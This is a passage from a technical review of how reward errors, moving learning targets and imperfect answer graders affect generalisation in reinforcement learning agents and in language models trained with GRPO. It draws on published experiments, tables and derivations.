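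Their image task randomised labels instead of multiplying rewards. The agent started in the centre of a hidden handwritten digit, uncovered a small window with each move and earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the image's label. If the label was wrong, the same wrong answer earned the reward every time that image came up. As the share of random labels rose, performance on new images got worse, but agents could still memorise the training set of 10,000 images perfectly, though they needed a larger network, the 18-layer ResNet-18, to do so. A training set of that size did not prevent memorisation, presumably because the network could tell the images apart and had room to store a label for each.

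### Mazes with flipped rewards

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) reports scores from the other test, which trained agents in small mazes containing five objects. Two diamonds were worth 1 each, a bomb and a thunderbolt were worth −1 each, and a key worth 0.1 ended the episode. An agent that failed to reach the key within 200 steps lost 1. The best possible return was 2.1.

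In the training levels, each object's reward changed sign with a fixed probability, so a diamond might give a reward of -1 and a bomb a reward of +1. The level's identifying number determined the flips, so they were the same each time the agent played that level. The researchers rescaled the rewards to keep the best possible return at 2.1, discarded levels in which every object was negative, and left the test levels unchanged. They trained the agent with A3C, an algorithm in which several workers play separate copies of the game and update one shared network.

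The table below shows results in the simplest maze, an empty room of 9 by 9 squares, for convolutional networks, which scan the grid with small filters. The first number in each cell is the return on the training levels, measured with the flipped rewards. The second is the return on held-out levels, measured with the true reward.

| Training levels | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | 50% flipped |
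|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.8 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 1.1 | 2.0 / 0.3 | 2.0 / −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.2 / 0.5 | 1.2 / −0.1 |

With 1,000 levels, flipping 20% of the rewards lowered the training return only from 2.1 to 2.0, but it lowered the held-out return from 2.0 to 1.1. This is direct evidence that fixed reward errors in training can harm performance on new levels while barely changing the training return. At a flip rate of 50%, an object's appearance does not predict its reward, so a good held-out score is impossible. The agents still reached a training return of 2.0 on 1,000 of these levels, which they could only do by memorising which objects gave a reward in each one.

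With 10,000 levels, the agents could no longer fit all the errors. Their training return at the 20% flip rate fell to 1.6, but their held-out return rose to 1.5. The flips reduced return by 0.6, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 levels. The increase in levels also shrank this reduction from 0.7 to 0.5 in fully connected networks, whose structure does not encode position, and from 0.8 to 0.4 in larger convolutional networks. In terms of the two-route example, more levels moved the agents from memorising towards averaging.

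The drop in score is harder to interpret for very small training sets. With 10 levels, flipping 20% of the rewards lowered the score on held-out levels by only 0.2, but these agents had scored −0.1 without any flips, so their score could not fall much further.

More levels hardly helped when 40% of the rewards were flipped. The convolutional networks lost 1.7 with 1,000 levels and 1.6 with 10,000. The rescaling may be largely responsible, because levels with a negative diamond tend to have fewer positive objects, so their rewards are multiplied by a larger factor and the penalty grows. The published rules, which include a limit of 2 on the size of any reward, imply that a diamond was worth about 0.5 on average across training levels at the 20% flip rate but less than 0.1 at 40%. At 40%, an agent that learned this average perfectly would have had almost no reason to collect diamonds. The poor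 held-out scores at that rate therefore probably reflect the small average reward as well as memorised errors.

Each score is the average of the best three of 20 training runs, ranked by their return on the training levels. This excludes runs that failed outright, but it also hides the spread between runs and, when rewards are flipped, favours the agents that memorised most. Because the training returns count flipped rewards, the difference between the two numbers in a cell is not a true generalisation gap. Comparing held-out returns across a row avoids this problem.

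Results were similar in the two harder mazes, which had obstacles or narrow tunnels. Agents reached almost the best possible training return on small sets of flipped levels, but in the tunnels they hit the limits of memorisation with fewer levels. Even there, agents trained on 10,000 heavily randomised levels earned far more in training than an untrained agent, whose return would be negative.

### Randomness that does not prevent memorisation

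An agent that memorises a fixed list of moves fails if something disturbs one of them. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues therefore tested whether disturbances during training would discourage memorisation. These included starting the agent on a random square and sticky actions, in which the environment ignores the chosen action 25% of the time and repeats the previous one. Random starts raised held-out scores slightly in the empty room, and sticky actions had a similar effect. Agents still fitted randomised training levels almost perfectly. In the maze with obstacles, combining the two made large sets of random levels harder to memorise, but in the tunnels it made little difference to training scores.

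This is less surprising if the agent has memorised what each object is worth in a given level. Random starts and repeated moves do not change whether a diamond's reward is positive or negative, so the agent can still collect the right objects by a different path. The agents also overfitted despite sampling their actions and receiving an entropy bonus. The study did not compare them with agents trained without the bonus, so it cannot show whether the bonus reduced memorisation.

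Testing on the training levels with the same disturbances did not reliably reveal the overfitting either. In the empty room, agents that failed on held-out levels still scored highly on their training levels despite sticky actions and random starts.

### Do networks that fit errors generalise worse?

The comparison between network types seems to support the claim that more sensitive agents generalise worse. Fully connected networks fitted flipped training rewards slightly better than ordinary convolutional networks did, but generalised worse when rewards were correct. With 10,000 levels and half the rewards flipped, the fully connected networks earned 1.3 in training, compared with 1.2 for the convolutional networks. With 1,000 levels and no flips, the fully connected networks scored 1.6 on held-out levels and the convolutional networks scored 2.0.

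The larger convolutional networks do not fit this pattern. They memorised more than the other two types, earning 1.6 in training with 10,000 levels and half the rewards flipped. But with correct rewards they matched or beat the ordinary convolutional networks on held-out levels, except with 10 training levels, where all three types did badly. A network that can memorise reward errors evidently does not have to generalise poorly.

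The results for reward sensitivity, measured as the loss in held-out return, do not support the claim either. With 1,000 levels and 20% of rewards flipped, the fully connected networks lost 0.7, the larger convolutional networks 0.8 and the ordinary convolutional networks 0.9. The fully connected networks had generalised worst, so they perhaps lost least because their held-out return was already lower. The comparison is too limited to refute the claim, since it covers only three network types and a selection of the best runs.

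Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues attributed the advantage of convolutional networks to their fit with the task. These networks apply the same filter everywhere on the grid, and in the original mazes a diamond has the same value wherever it appears. Flipping the rewards breaks that regularity by making an object's value depend on the whole layout.

### Noise that an agent can average out

Noise drawn anew for each reward needs different remedies, because the main problem is variance. Romoff and colleagues trained an additional network to predict the reward and updated the value function with the prediction instead of the observed reward. For small problems without neural networks, they proved that this cannot increase the variance of the update if the reward and the value of the next state are not negatively correlated.

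The experiments used PPO on four simulated robots and added new Gaussian noise to the reward at every step. On average, the method improved on the better of two baselines by 29% when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 and by 176% at 0.4. Without noise it did 8% worse, so the extra network reduces performance when the reward is already accurate. The large percentages can be misleading because the improvement is divided by the baseline's advantage over a random policy, which is tiny when the baseline barely learns. One robot's gain reached 2,044% when random numbers replaced 40% of the rewards.

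In the Atari game Breakout, the standard algorithm's average raw return fell from 252 without noise to 7 with noise of standard deviation 0.4, while the version with reward estimation fell from 271 to 210. In Pong, however, both ended at about −20, close to the −20.7 of random play. These experiments tested agents only on the tasks they were trained on, so the results concern reward sensitivity, not generalisation.

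Reward estimation would probably do little to correct the fixed noise in the maze experiments. If the layout identifies the level, a predictor with enough capacity learns the flipped value of each diamond. The value function then still learns from the wrong rewards, but with less variance than without reward estimation.

A different remedy changes how the value function learns from its targets. The usual method, regression, minimises the squared distance between the network's estimate and a target value. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) favoured a classification method in which the network predicts probabilities for a set of value ranges. The target is a bell-shaped spread of probability over several neighbouring ranges, so a slightly wrong target still assigns some probability to the ranges next to it. The researchers expected this to reduce overfitting to noisy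 targets.

One experiment trained agents on stored play from 17 Atari games, adding to each stored reward a random number between 0 and a maximum of 0.1, 0.3 or 1.0. As the noise increased, agents that learned values by classification lost performance more slowly than agents that used regression. A related experiment used accurate rewards on 60 games. Classification beat regression when sticky actions made the games unpredictable, but the two performed about equally when the games were deterministic. Both results suggest that classification copes better with noisy targets.

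The reward test may not have used fresh noise, though, because the paper does not specify whether the noise was added once to each stored reward, which would make it fixed, or drawn again at every use. The noise also had a positive mean, so at the highest setting it added an average bonus of 0.5 per step. Like a constant bonus in the maze, this can favour longer episodes, so some of the decline may come from the changed objective rather than from randomness. Farebrother and colleagues tested on the same games they trained on, so their results do not show whether classification would help on new levels.

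### Gaps that arise with accurate rewards

The two randomisation studies date from 2018. A limited search found no repetition from 2025 or 2026 outside language models, where *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) is one recent study of training on random rewards. The 2018 scores come from small networks in simple environments, so they are a poor guide to how many levels a current agent would need. That number may well have grown, because the larger networks in the mazes memorised more random levels than the smaller ones.

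The studies show that reward errors alone can cause poor performance on new levels, but not that they cause the gaps found in ordinary benchmarks. Such gaps also appear when the reward is unaltered. In the mazes with no flips, agents trained on 10 levels scored 2.1 in training and −0.1 on held-out levels. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau gave Thrower five boxes and told the agent which one to hit, and found overfitting even with 100 training seeds. Cobbe and colleagues generated mazes with one constant reward at the goal, and still measured a sizeable gap after training on 20,000 of them. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported significant differences between training and test performance for PPO in every Procgen game.

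To attribute an existing generalisation gap to reward errors, researchers would need a different experiment, in which they correct the errors, retrain the agent and check whether its held-out return improves. In many simulated games there would be nothing to correct, because the score the program awards is the true reward by definition.

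## Studies of learning targets that change over time or differ between levels

An agent can learn from misleading training targets even if every reward is correct. Most algorithms train a value network whose targets depend on the current policy and the network's own estimates, both of which change throughout training. The targets also differ between levels in ways the agent cannot always see. Either problem could help explain the generalisation gaps that appear with accurate rewards. It is less certain whether we can learn much from this research about rewards that themselves change.

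### Why targets move when the reward does not

In temporal-difference learning, targets can change even when rewards stay the same. Each state's target is the reward for the next step plus γ times the current value estimate for the next state, a practice called bootstrapping. Suppose a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, leads to an exit worth 1, with γ = 0.9, no penalty for steps and all value estimates starting at 0. In the first round of updates, C's target is 1, but A and B have targets of 0 because the squares after them still have estimates of 0. B's target rises to 0.9 in the second round, and A's target reaches its correct value of 0.81 in the third.

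The policy is another source of change. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an untrained agent sees only states near the start and reaches distant ones as it improves. The true value of each state also rises with the agent's skill, so even a perfect estimate soon goes out of date.

### Lasting effects of early training

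Igl and colleagues suspected that a network trained on changing targets generalises worse even after the targets stop changing. This effect is hard to isolate in an agent, because altering its training also changes the data it collects. They therefore began with image classification on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained an 18-layer network for 2,500 epochs, or passes through the data, and altered the training data only in the first 1,000.

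One alteration gave every image a wrong label and corrected the same number of labels after each epoch. Another did the same but drew new wrong labels for the uncorrected images in every epoch. The last used correct labels throughout but started with a small fraction of the images and gradually added the rest. From epoch 1,000, all the networks trained on the same complete, correctly labelled data.

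| Alteration in the first 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, redrawn every epoch | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels, fixed until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Few images at first, all correctly labelled | 0.18% | 23.4% |

Training error hardly changed, but test error rose by 2.0 to 8.6 percentage points. Test accuracy had levelled off by the end, so more training on the correct data would probably not have removed the difference.

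The two kinds of wrong label correspond to fresh and fixed noise. Fixed errors did more damage, adding 4.4 points compared with 2.0 for fresh errors, although the network had 1,500 epochs to unlearn them. This fits the idea that networks can memorise fixed errors but have to average over fresh ones. However, the largest increase came from a shortage of varied data, with no wrong labels.

Igl and colleagues attribute the damage to what they call legacy features. A feature here is an aspect of the image that the network has learned to respond to. When the data change, the network tends to reuse existing features that are good enough instead of learning better ones. This implies that useless early features should do little harm, because the network would not reuse them.

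To check, the researchers trained networks for 700 epochs on data in which a fixed fraction was unaltered, then for 800 epochs on the full, correct data. They measured how useful the early features were by freezing them after the first phase and training only a new final layer on the correct data. Networks whose early features supported only about 30% accuracy recovered almost completely, while those whose features supported about 60% ended up markedly worse on test images. The first group's recovery also makes it unlikely that the networks had simply become too rigid to learn.

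If agents behave in the same way, a reward that is partly right early in training could do more lasting harm to generalisation than pure noise. This prediction is still far from being tested, because an agent with a useless reward would also collect poor data.

### Replacing the network during training

Igl and colleagues trained new networks on a damaged classifier's predictions for its training images, without the true labels. The new networks reached the same test accuracy as networks trained on unaltered data.

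Their method for agents, Iterated Relearning (ITER), applies this repeatedly. PPO trains a policy and value function as usual. After an initial period, a new network with random weights starts learning to imitate the current one on the data the agent collects. The new network also learns from the reward, and the weight on imitation gradually falls to zero. The new network then replaces the current one, and another new network starts learning from it. Igl's doctoral thesis, *Inductive Biases and Generalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), covers the same experiments and reports that performance dropped slightly after some replacements but always recovered quickly.

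In Multiroom, an agent crosses one to four connected rooms to reach a goal, and the layout is new in each episode. ITER raised PPO's average return over 12 seeds, and the advantage was largest in layouts with more rooms. The training and test layouts came from the same very large set, so the result shows more efficient learning across layouts but does not measure a generalisation gap.

In the Procgen experiments, agents trained on 500 levels of each of six games and were tested on held-out levels, with five runs per game and about 750 million frames per run. ITER improved average test performance both for PPO and for a stronger method that limits how much information the network keeps about each image. In Climber, it raised the test score without raising the training score, as expected if it improves only the features. In BigFish, it raised both. Igl and colleagues published these results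 as curves, without a table of scores. They chose games in which PPO had a sizeable generalisation gap and did better than random play, so the average may overstate the benefit for Procgen as a whole.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from making targets move less. Igl and colleagues cite earlier research in which copying a classifier into a new network of the same design improved test accuracy on data that never changed. ITER might therefore help an agent even if its targets were perfectly stable. The image experiments are better evidence about the effect of moving targets, because the researchers introduced the changes themselves and measured the harm.

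### Temporal-difference learning and uneven targets

Bootstrapped targets may also affect generalisation through the order in which an agent learns. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simple case in which the policy is fixed and the agent stores a separate value for every state. They split the error in these values into patterns across states. Under temporal-difference learning, the size of pattern i after training time t is

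e^(−t(1 − γλᵢ)) × its initial size

where λᵢ describes how smooth the pattern is. A pattern that is the same in every state has λ = 1, and one that changes sign at every step has λ = −1. With γ = 0.99, the smooth pattern shrinks at a rate of 0.01 and the alternating one at 1.99, which is 199 times as fast. An agent that learns directly from complete returns corrects all patterns at the same rate.

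Temporal-difference learning therefore learns sharp differences between neighbouring states long before it learns the overall level. Neural networks generalise by giving similar states similar values, so training on these early targets pushes them towards treating states separately. Lyle and colleagues illustrated this by training networks first on rapidly varying functions and then on a real value function. The networks fitted the value function on the training states but were inaccurate on states in between, much as the image classifiers had kept poor features.

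The same equations imply that reward errors would affect value estimates from the start of learning, although Lyle and colleagues did not test this. If all estimates start at zero, each state's value initially moves in proportion to its immediate reward. A fixed error that varies from state to state would therefore enter the first targets in full, before information about later rewards had spread back to earlier states. Noise drawn anew at each visit would enter them too, but would average out over repeated visits.

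Lyle and colleagues tested for weak generalisation between states in real agents by updating a network on one state at a time and recording how its predictions changed for all the others. The rank of the resulting matrix, which they call the update rank, indicates how separately the network treats states. The matrix has full rank if each update affects only its own state, as in a lookup table, and rank one if all updates change the predictions in the same way.

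In Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank of DQN agents started low and had risen considerably after about 5 million frames. It stayed low in agents trained without any reward, so seeing game images was not enough to cause the increase. In Procgen, a value network with no connection to the policy had the highest update rank early in training and policy networks had the lowest, though the policy networks later overtook it in some games.

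Lyle and colleagues then trained a new network to imitate the final policy of each trained PPO agent. ITER, by contrast, replaces the network several times during training. The new networks scored considerably higher than the original agents on held-out levels in bigfish, caveflyer, chaser, climber and bossfight, and their generalisation gap was no worse in the other games.

The agents trained on only 10 levels per game instead of the usual 200, so the gains might be smaller under the standard protocol. The imitation objective also included an entropy term, which may have changed how random the policy was and therefore its score, as randomness did in Keshari's tests. The new network was trained with neither temporal-difference learning nor moving targets, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

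### Value networks that recognise levels

Targets can also differ between levels at a single moment in training. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from Ninja, a Procgen game in which the agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a goal on the right. The opening scenes of two levels differ only in background and wall colours, and the best action in both is to move right. But a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. With γ = 0.999, a common setting for Procgen, the value of the opening scene is about 9.76 in the short level and 9.51 in the long one.

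Nothing relevant in the opening scene indicates how far away the goal is. A network can predict both values correctly only by recognising the level, for example from its black or blue background. In a new level, such a difference is aleatoric uncertainty, which experience in the training levels would not remove. Standard PPO agents for Procgen use one network for both the policy and the value function, so features that identify levels can also affect which actions the agent chooses.

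A PPO agent trained on 200 levels predicted a higher value for the short level. In one Ninja level, its value estimate rose almost linearly from start to finish, as it would if it were based on the number of remaining steps. The estimates of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this linear rise. In another comparison, Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that agents with larger errors in their value estimates scored better on held-out levels. This is limited evidence of a causal link, because training on more levels would be expected to raise both the test score and the value error, even if neither affected the other.

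Raileanu and Fergus give the policy and value function separate networks. Separation alone fails, as Cobbe and colleagues had found, because the policy network learns too little from the noisy policy gradient. Their method, DAAC, therefore also trains the policy network to predict the advantage of each action, which depends less on how many steps remain. An extension, IDAAC, trains a second small network to predict which of two observations came first in an episode, and trains the policy's features to make that prediction impossible. Those features should then carry little information about the number of steps left.

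The scores below are averages over the 16 Procgen games and 10 seeds, as a percentage of PPO's score. The comparison includes UCB-DrAC, which alters the images during training, and PPG, which uses separate networks but periodically trains the policy network to predict values.

| Method | Training levels | Held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
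| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did better than DAAC in training but worse on held-out levels, so DAAC's better held-out performance does not come from learning the training levels better. DAAC and IDAAC differ by only 1.4 points, with standard deviations of about 6, so nearly all the improvement comes from separating the networks and predicting advantages. Tests on four games indicate that both matter. Performance fell when one network predicted both advantages and values, and when the networks were separate but the policy network predicted values instead of advantages. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge having no firm theoretical explanation for why predicting advantages helps.

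For a value network, differences in return between similar-looking levels resemble fixed noise. The agents in the flipped-reward mazes memorised the false rewards in each level, and Raileanu and Fergus's agents did much the same with correct rewards. But separate policy and value networks, as in DAAC, would probably not protect an agent against false rewards. DAAC calculates each advantage from the observed reward, so a diamond with a flipped reward would still give the policy network a wrong target.

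### From moving targets to a changed reward

In all these experiments with agents, the reward function stayed the same. Targets that move because the agent is improving usually stop changing eventually, and the best policy does not change. After a reward shift, by contrast, the agent usually has to abandon behaviour that used to be right. Evidence that moving targets harm generalisation is therefore only indirect evidence about the effects of reward shifts.

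The image experiment with fixed wrong labels is the closest parallel to a designer discovering a faulty reward and gradually correcting it during training. It implies that an agent trained this way could reach a high return on its training levels but do worse on new ones than an agent that had the correct reward throughout. Transferring the finished policy to a new network might remove this disadvantage. To find out, researchers would need to train both agents on Procgen levels, give them the same amount of training on the correct reward, and compare their returns on held-out levels before and after the transfer.

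A reward shift may also expose a loss of plasticity, the ability to keep learning. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) describes one form of this, capacity loss, in which networks become less able to fit new target functions as reinforcement learning proceeds. In tests on a sequence of handwritten-digit tasks, capacity loss was greatest in small networks of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Lyle proposes regularising the network's features to limit capacity loss.

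After a reward shift, an agent with capacity loss would struggle to learn the new reward even on its training levels, while an agent with legacy features would learn those levels well but get a low return on held-out ones. If an experiment reported only the training return or only the held-out return, readers could easily confuse the two problems.

### Adapting to a local change in reward

Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), described in *The LoCA Regret* (2020), directly tests how an agent responds to a shift in reward. The agent first trains in an environment where an episode can end at T1, for a reward of 4, or at T2, for a reward of 2. In the second phase, T1's reward drops to 1 while T2's stays at 2. The agent starts every episode of this phase in a small zone around T1 that it cannot leave, so it observes the new reward but never revisits the rest of the environment. It receives no signal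 that anything has changed.

This small change reverses the best policy almost everywhere. With γ = 0.97, for example, T1 is at first the better destination unless it is at least 23 steps further away than T2. After the change, T2 is better unless T1 is at least 23 steps closer. An agent that only stores values has no experience to correct its estimates for distant states, but one with a model of the environment can in principle change one reward in the model and work out the consequences everywhere else.

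The original test measured performance in a third phase, when the agent could again visit the whole environment. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) argues that almost any algorithm can adapt once it collects data everywhere, and that better exploration or features could speed this up without a model. It therefore measures performance in the second phase, when the agent sees only the area around T1. An agent counts as adaptive only if its policy becomes close to optimal across the environment during this phase. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes the same standard.

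LoCA thus tests whether an agent can use new information about rewards in states it has not revisited. This is a form of generalisation, but within one environment that the agent has already trained in, so an agent could pass the test and still fail on held-out levels.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) adds noise to the shift. In a variant called LoCA1, the rewards in the first phase come from Gaussian distributions with means of 4 and 2. A second variant, LoCA2, also changes how actions affect the agent's state. The noise makes adaptation harder because a low reward at T1 could be either a bad draw or the start of a lasting change.

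An agent can become less sensitive to fresh noise by responding more slowly to reward shifts. Suppose an agent keeps a running estimate of T1's reward and moves it 10% of the way towards each new reading. After the mean drops from 4 to 1, the estimate takes 11 visits on average to fall below T2's reward of 2. Moving it by only 1% per reading cuts the effect of fresh noise from 23% of the noise's standard deviation to 7%, but the estimate then takes 110 visits to fall below 2. A test with noisy rewards may therefore rank agents in the opposite order from a test with reward shifts.

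### Successor features

Another way to speed up adaptation is to store what the agent expects to encounter separately from what it is worth. McLeod, Lo and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning*, do this with successor features. They describe each state and action by a list of features x, such as whether the step reaches the north or south exit, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, x · w. The successor features ψ are the discounted totals of these features that the agent expects to collect under a given policy. The value is then

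Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Suppose a policy's successor features at the start of a maze are 0.4 for the north exit and 0.3 for the south. If only the north exit has a prize of 1, the value of the start is 0.4. When the prize moves to the south exit, the agent only has to learn new weights, which is ordinary regression, and the value becomes 0.3. McLeod and colleagues proved that, once the successor features are accurate, the bound on the squared value error falls roughly as log(T)/T with the number of observations T, compared with about 1/√T for learning values directly.

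One set of experiments used a T-shaped maze with four goals: two with constant rewards, one with a very noisy reward around a fixed mean, and one whose reward drifted slowly. The agent had to predict the return from heading to each goal. Over 30 runs, successor features tracked the changing rewards much better than a standard temporal-difference method. When the agent could also choose where to gather data, it came to concentrate on the drifting goal, where there was still something to learn, if it used successor features, but kept returning to the noisy goal if it used temporal-difference learning.

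The method adapts quickly only for policies whose successor features the agent has already learned. Features learned for a route to the north exit, for example, do not give the shortest route to the south. The researchers designed the reward features by hand, and found that sharing features too widely between states could make predictions worse than those of temporal-difference learning. They measured prediction accuracy in familiar environments, so the results do not show whether successor features improve performance on held-out levels.

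Replay, in which an agent repeatedly trains on stored past experience, made the temporal-difference method worse in these experiments because the stored rewards were out of date. It helped the successor-feature method, which learned the rewards from new observations and used the stored experience only to learn how the agent moves through the maze.

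## Language models trained with unreliable graders

In RLVR, unlike in most of the experiments on moving targets, the rewards are often wrong, because the programs that grade a language model's answers make mistakes. A maths grader compares the model's final answer with an answer key, so it errs if the key is wrong or it does not recognise an equivalent answer. A programming grader runs the model's code against a set of tests, which faulty code may pass. Each question corresponds to a level, and each answer is an episode with one reward at the end.

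### Group-relative training

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without a value function. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, for example 8 or 16, and the grader gives each one a reward of 0 or 1. GRPO then works out the advantage of each answer over the rest of its group:

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

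Suppose two answers in a group of eight are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the grader mistakenly passes one of the wrong answers, the three passed answers each have an advantage of 1.29 and the other five −0.77. The update reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right ones. If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

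### False positives, false negatives and Youden's index

A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader passes, and a false negative is a right answer that it fails. Youden's index combines the two error rates:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

A perfect grader has J = 1, and one that passes right and wrong answers equally often has J = 0.

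Graders that compare answers by fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. A program that matches text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) measured this by rewriting reference answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection was an error. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports that four grader configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers. Language models used as graders more often err by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, the survey gives 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based grader, compared with 16.2% and 33.6% for a language model. J is therefore about 0.90 for the rule-based grader and 0.50 for the language model.

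### Learning, drift and unlearning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* how J affects training with GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, every answer is either right or wrong, and p is the probability that the language model gives a wrong one. Training adjusts a number z, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so raising z makes wrong answers more likely.

Policy-gradient methods multiply each answer's advantage by the slope of its log-probability with respect to z. That slope is 1 − p for a wrong answer and −p for a right one. If f(right) and f(wrong) are the average advantages, the average push on z is

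p(1 − p) f(wrong) − (1 − p)p f(right) = −p(1 − p) [f(right) − f(wrong)]

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With a learning rate of η, p therefore changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η [p(1 − p)]² [f(right) − f(wrong)]

Grading errors enter through the difference in advantages. A right answer passes with probability 1 − FNR and a wrong one with probability FPR, where FNR and FPR are the false-negative and false-positive rates, so their average rewards differ by J. GRPO divides this by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ(p), which gives

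dp/dt = −η (J / σ(p)) p²(1 − p)²

Every factor on the right-hand side except J is positive as long as the model sometimes gives right answers and sometimes wrong ones. If J is above 0, wrong answers become rarer and the model learns. If J is 0, the share of wrong answers drifts randomly, with no average change. If J is below 0, the model unlearns, and eventually almost all its answers are wrong.

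Take a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.3, so that J = 0.5. If half the model's answers are wrong, the grader passes 45% of them overall and σ is √(0.45 × 0.55) = 0.497. A perfect grader would give σ = 0.5. Learning therefore proceeds at 0.5 × 0.5/0.497, or about half the clean speed. The same calculation gives different results at other error rates:

| Share of answers that are wrong | σ, perfect grader | σ, noisy grader | Speed relative to clean training |
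|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.300 | 0.433 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.300 | 0.477 | 0.31 |
| 1% | 0.099 | 0.460 | 0.11 |

Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, but this holds only when about half the answers are wrong. When nearly all answers are right, a perfect grader's rewards hardly vary, so dividing by σ greatly magnifies the remaining differences. False negatives keep the rewards varying, which removes this advantage. Late in training, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect grader but only 1/t with false negatives.

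They conclude that noise changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, provided J is positive. This conclusion depends on leaving out the KL penalty, a common addition that discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. With the penalty, training settles where the effect of the reward balances the effect of the penalty. A lower J weakens the effect of the reward, so the final error rate is higher however long training lasts. The equation also implies that a model that never produces a right answer to a question cannot learn one, even from a perfect grader.

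### Random errors in programming tasks

Rad and colleagues tested the predictions on Python programming problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. They trained it on 10,239 problems for two passes, without a KL penalty. To add fresh noise, they decided independently for each answer whether to flip the correct pass or fail result. They then measured accuracy on 594 validation problems not used in training, and ran each setting five times.

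| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Validation accuracy | Change from the original model, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The change of direction around J = 0 is clear, and it carries over to new problems. Every model trained for the same 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues leave open where longer runs would end, so the results do not establish "rate, not fate". Noise also slows learning on the training problems, so the lower validation scores do not imply a larger generalisation gap.

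With J at 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their late-training formulas, but those formulas predict the opposite, that error falls faster without false negatives. Their main equation fits the results better. At the original model's accuracy of 12.8%, it predicts 52% of the clean speed with only false negatives and 23% with only false positives. Accuracy actually rose by 40% and 23% of the clean gain, respectively. The fit is still loose, and for J = 0.7 the equation predicts 52%, but the model achieved 73%. The equation also treats all problems as equally hard. But it suggests why false positives are worse for a weak model, since most of its answers are wrong and each wrong answer could be marked correct.

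J also does not account for how errors are grouped. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems with three tests each, and scored it on 90 others with the correct tests. They drew new errors each time a problem came up. In one version, all test results for a group of answers flipped together with a fixed probability. The average validation score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached without added errors up to a flip rate of 20%. It was about two points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40% and above. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss remains possible.

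Flipping answers or test results individually lowered validation scores more than flipping the whole group. At a flip rate of 10%, the best validation score was 0.891 with whole-group flips, 0.864 when each answer could flip separately and 0.854 when each test result could, compared with 0.900 for clean training. The average reward for a given answer is the same under all three kinds of flipping, so the difference may come from GRPO's normalisation. When the whole group flips, every advantage keeps its size and changes sign, so with a flip rate of e the average advantage is 1 − 2e times the clean one. Individual flips can change the ranking of the answers and the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Apart from those for whole-group flips, most of the comparisons rest on one or two runs.

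Random errors can also do far more harm than this. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which independent flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, so they may have been too short and too constrained to reach the accuracy reached without flips.

### Correcting rewards when the error rates are known

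For a reward of 0 or 1, Wang and colleagues' correction for known error rates is

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

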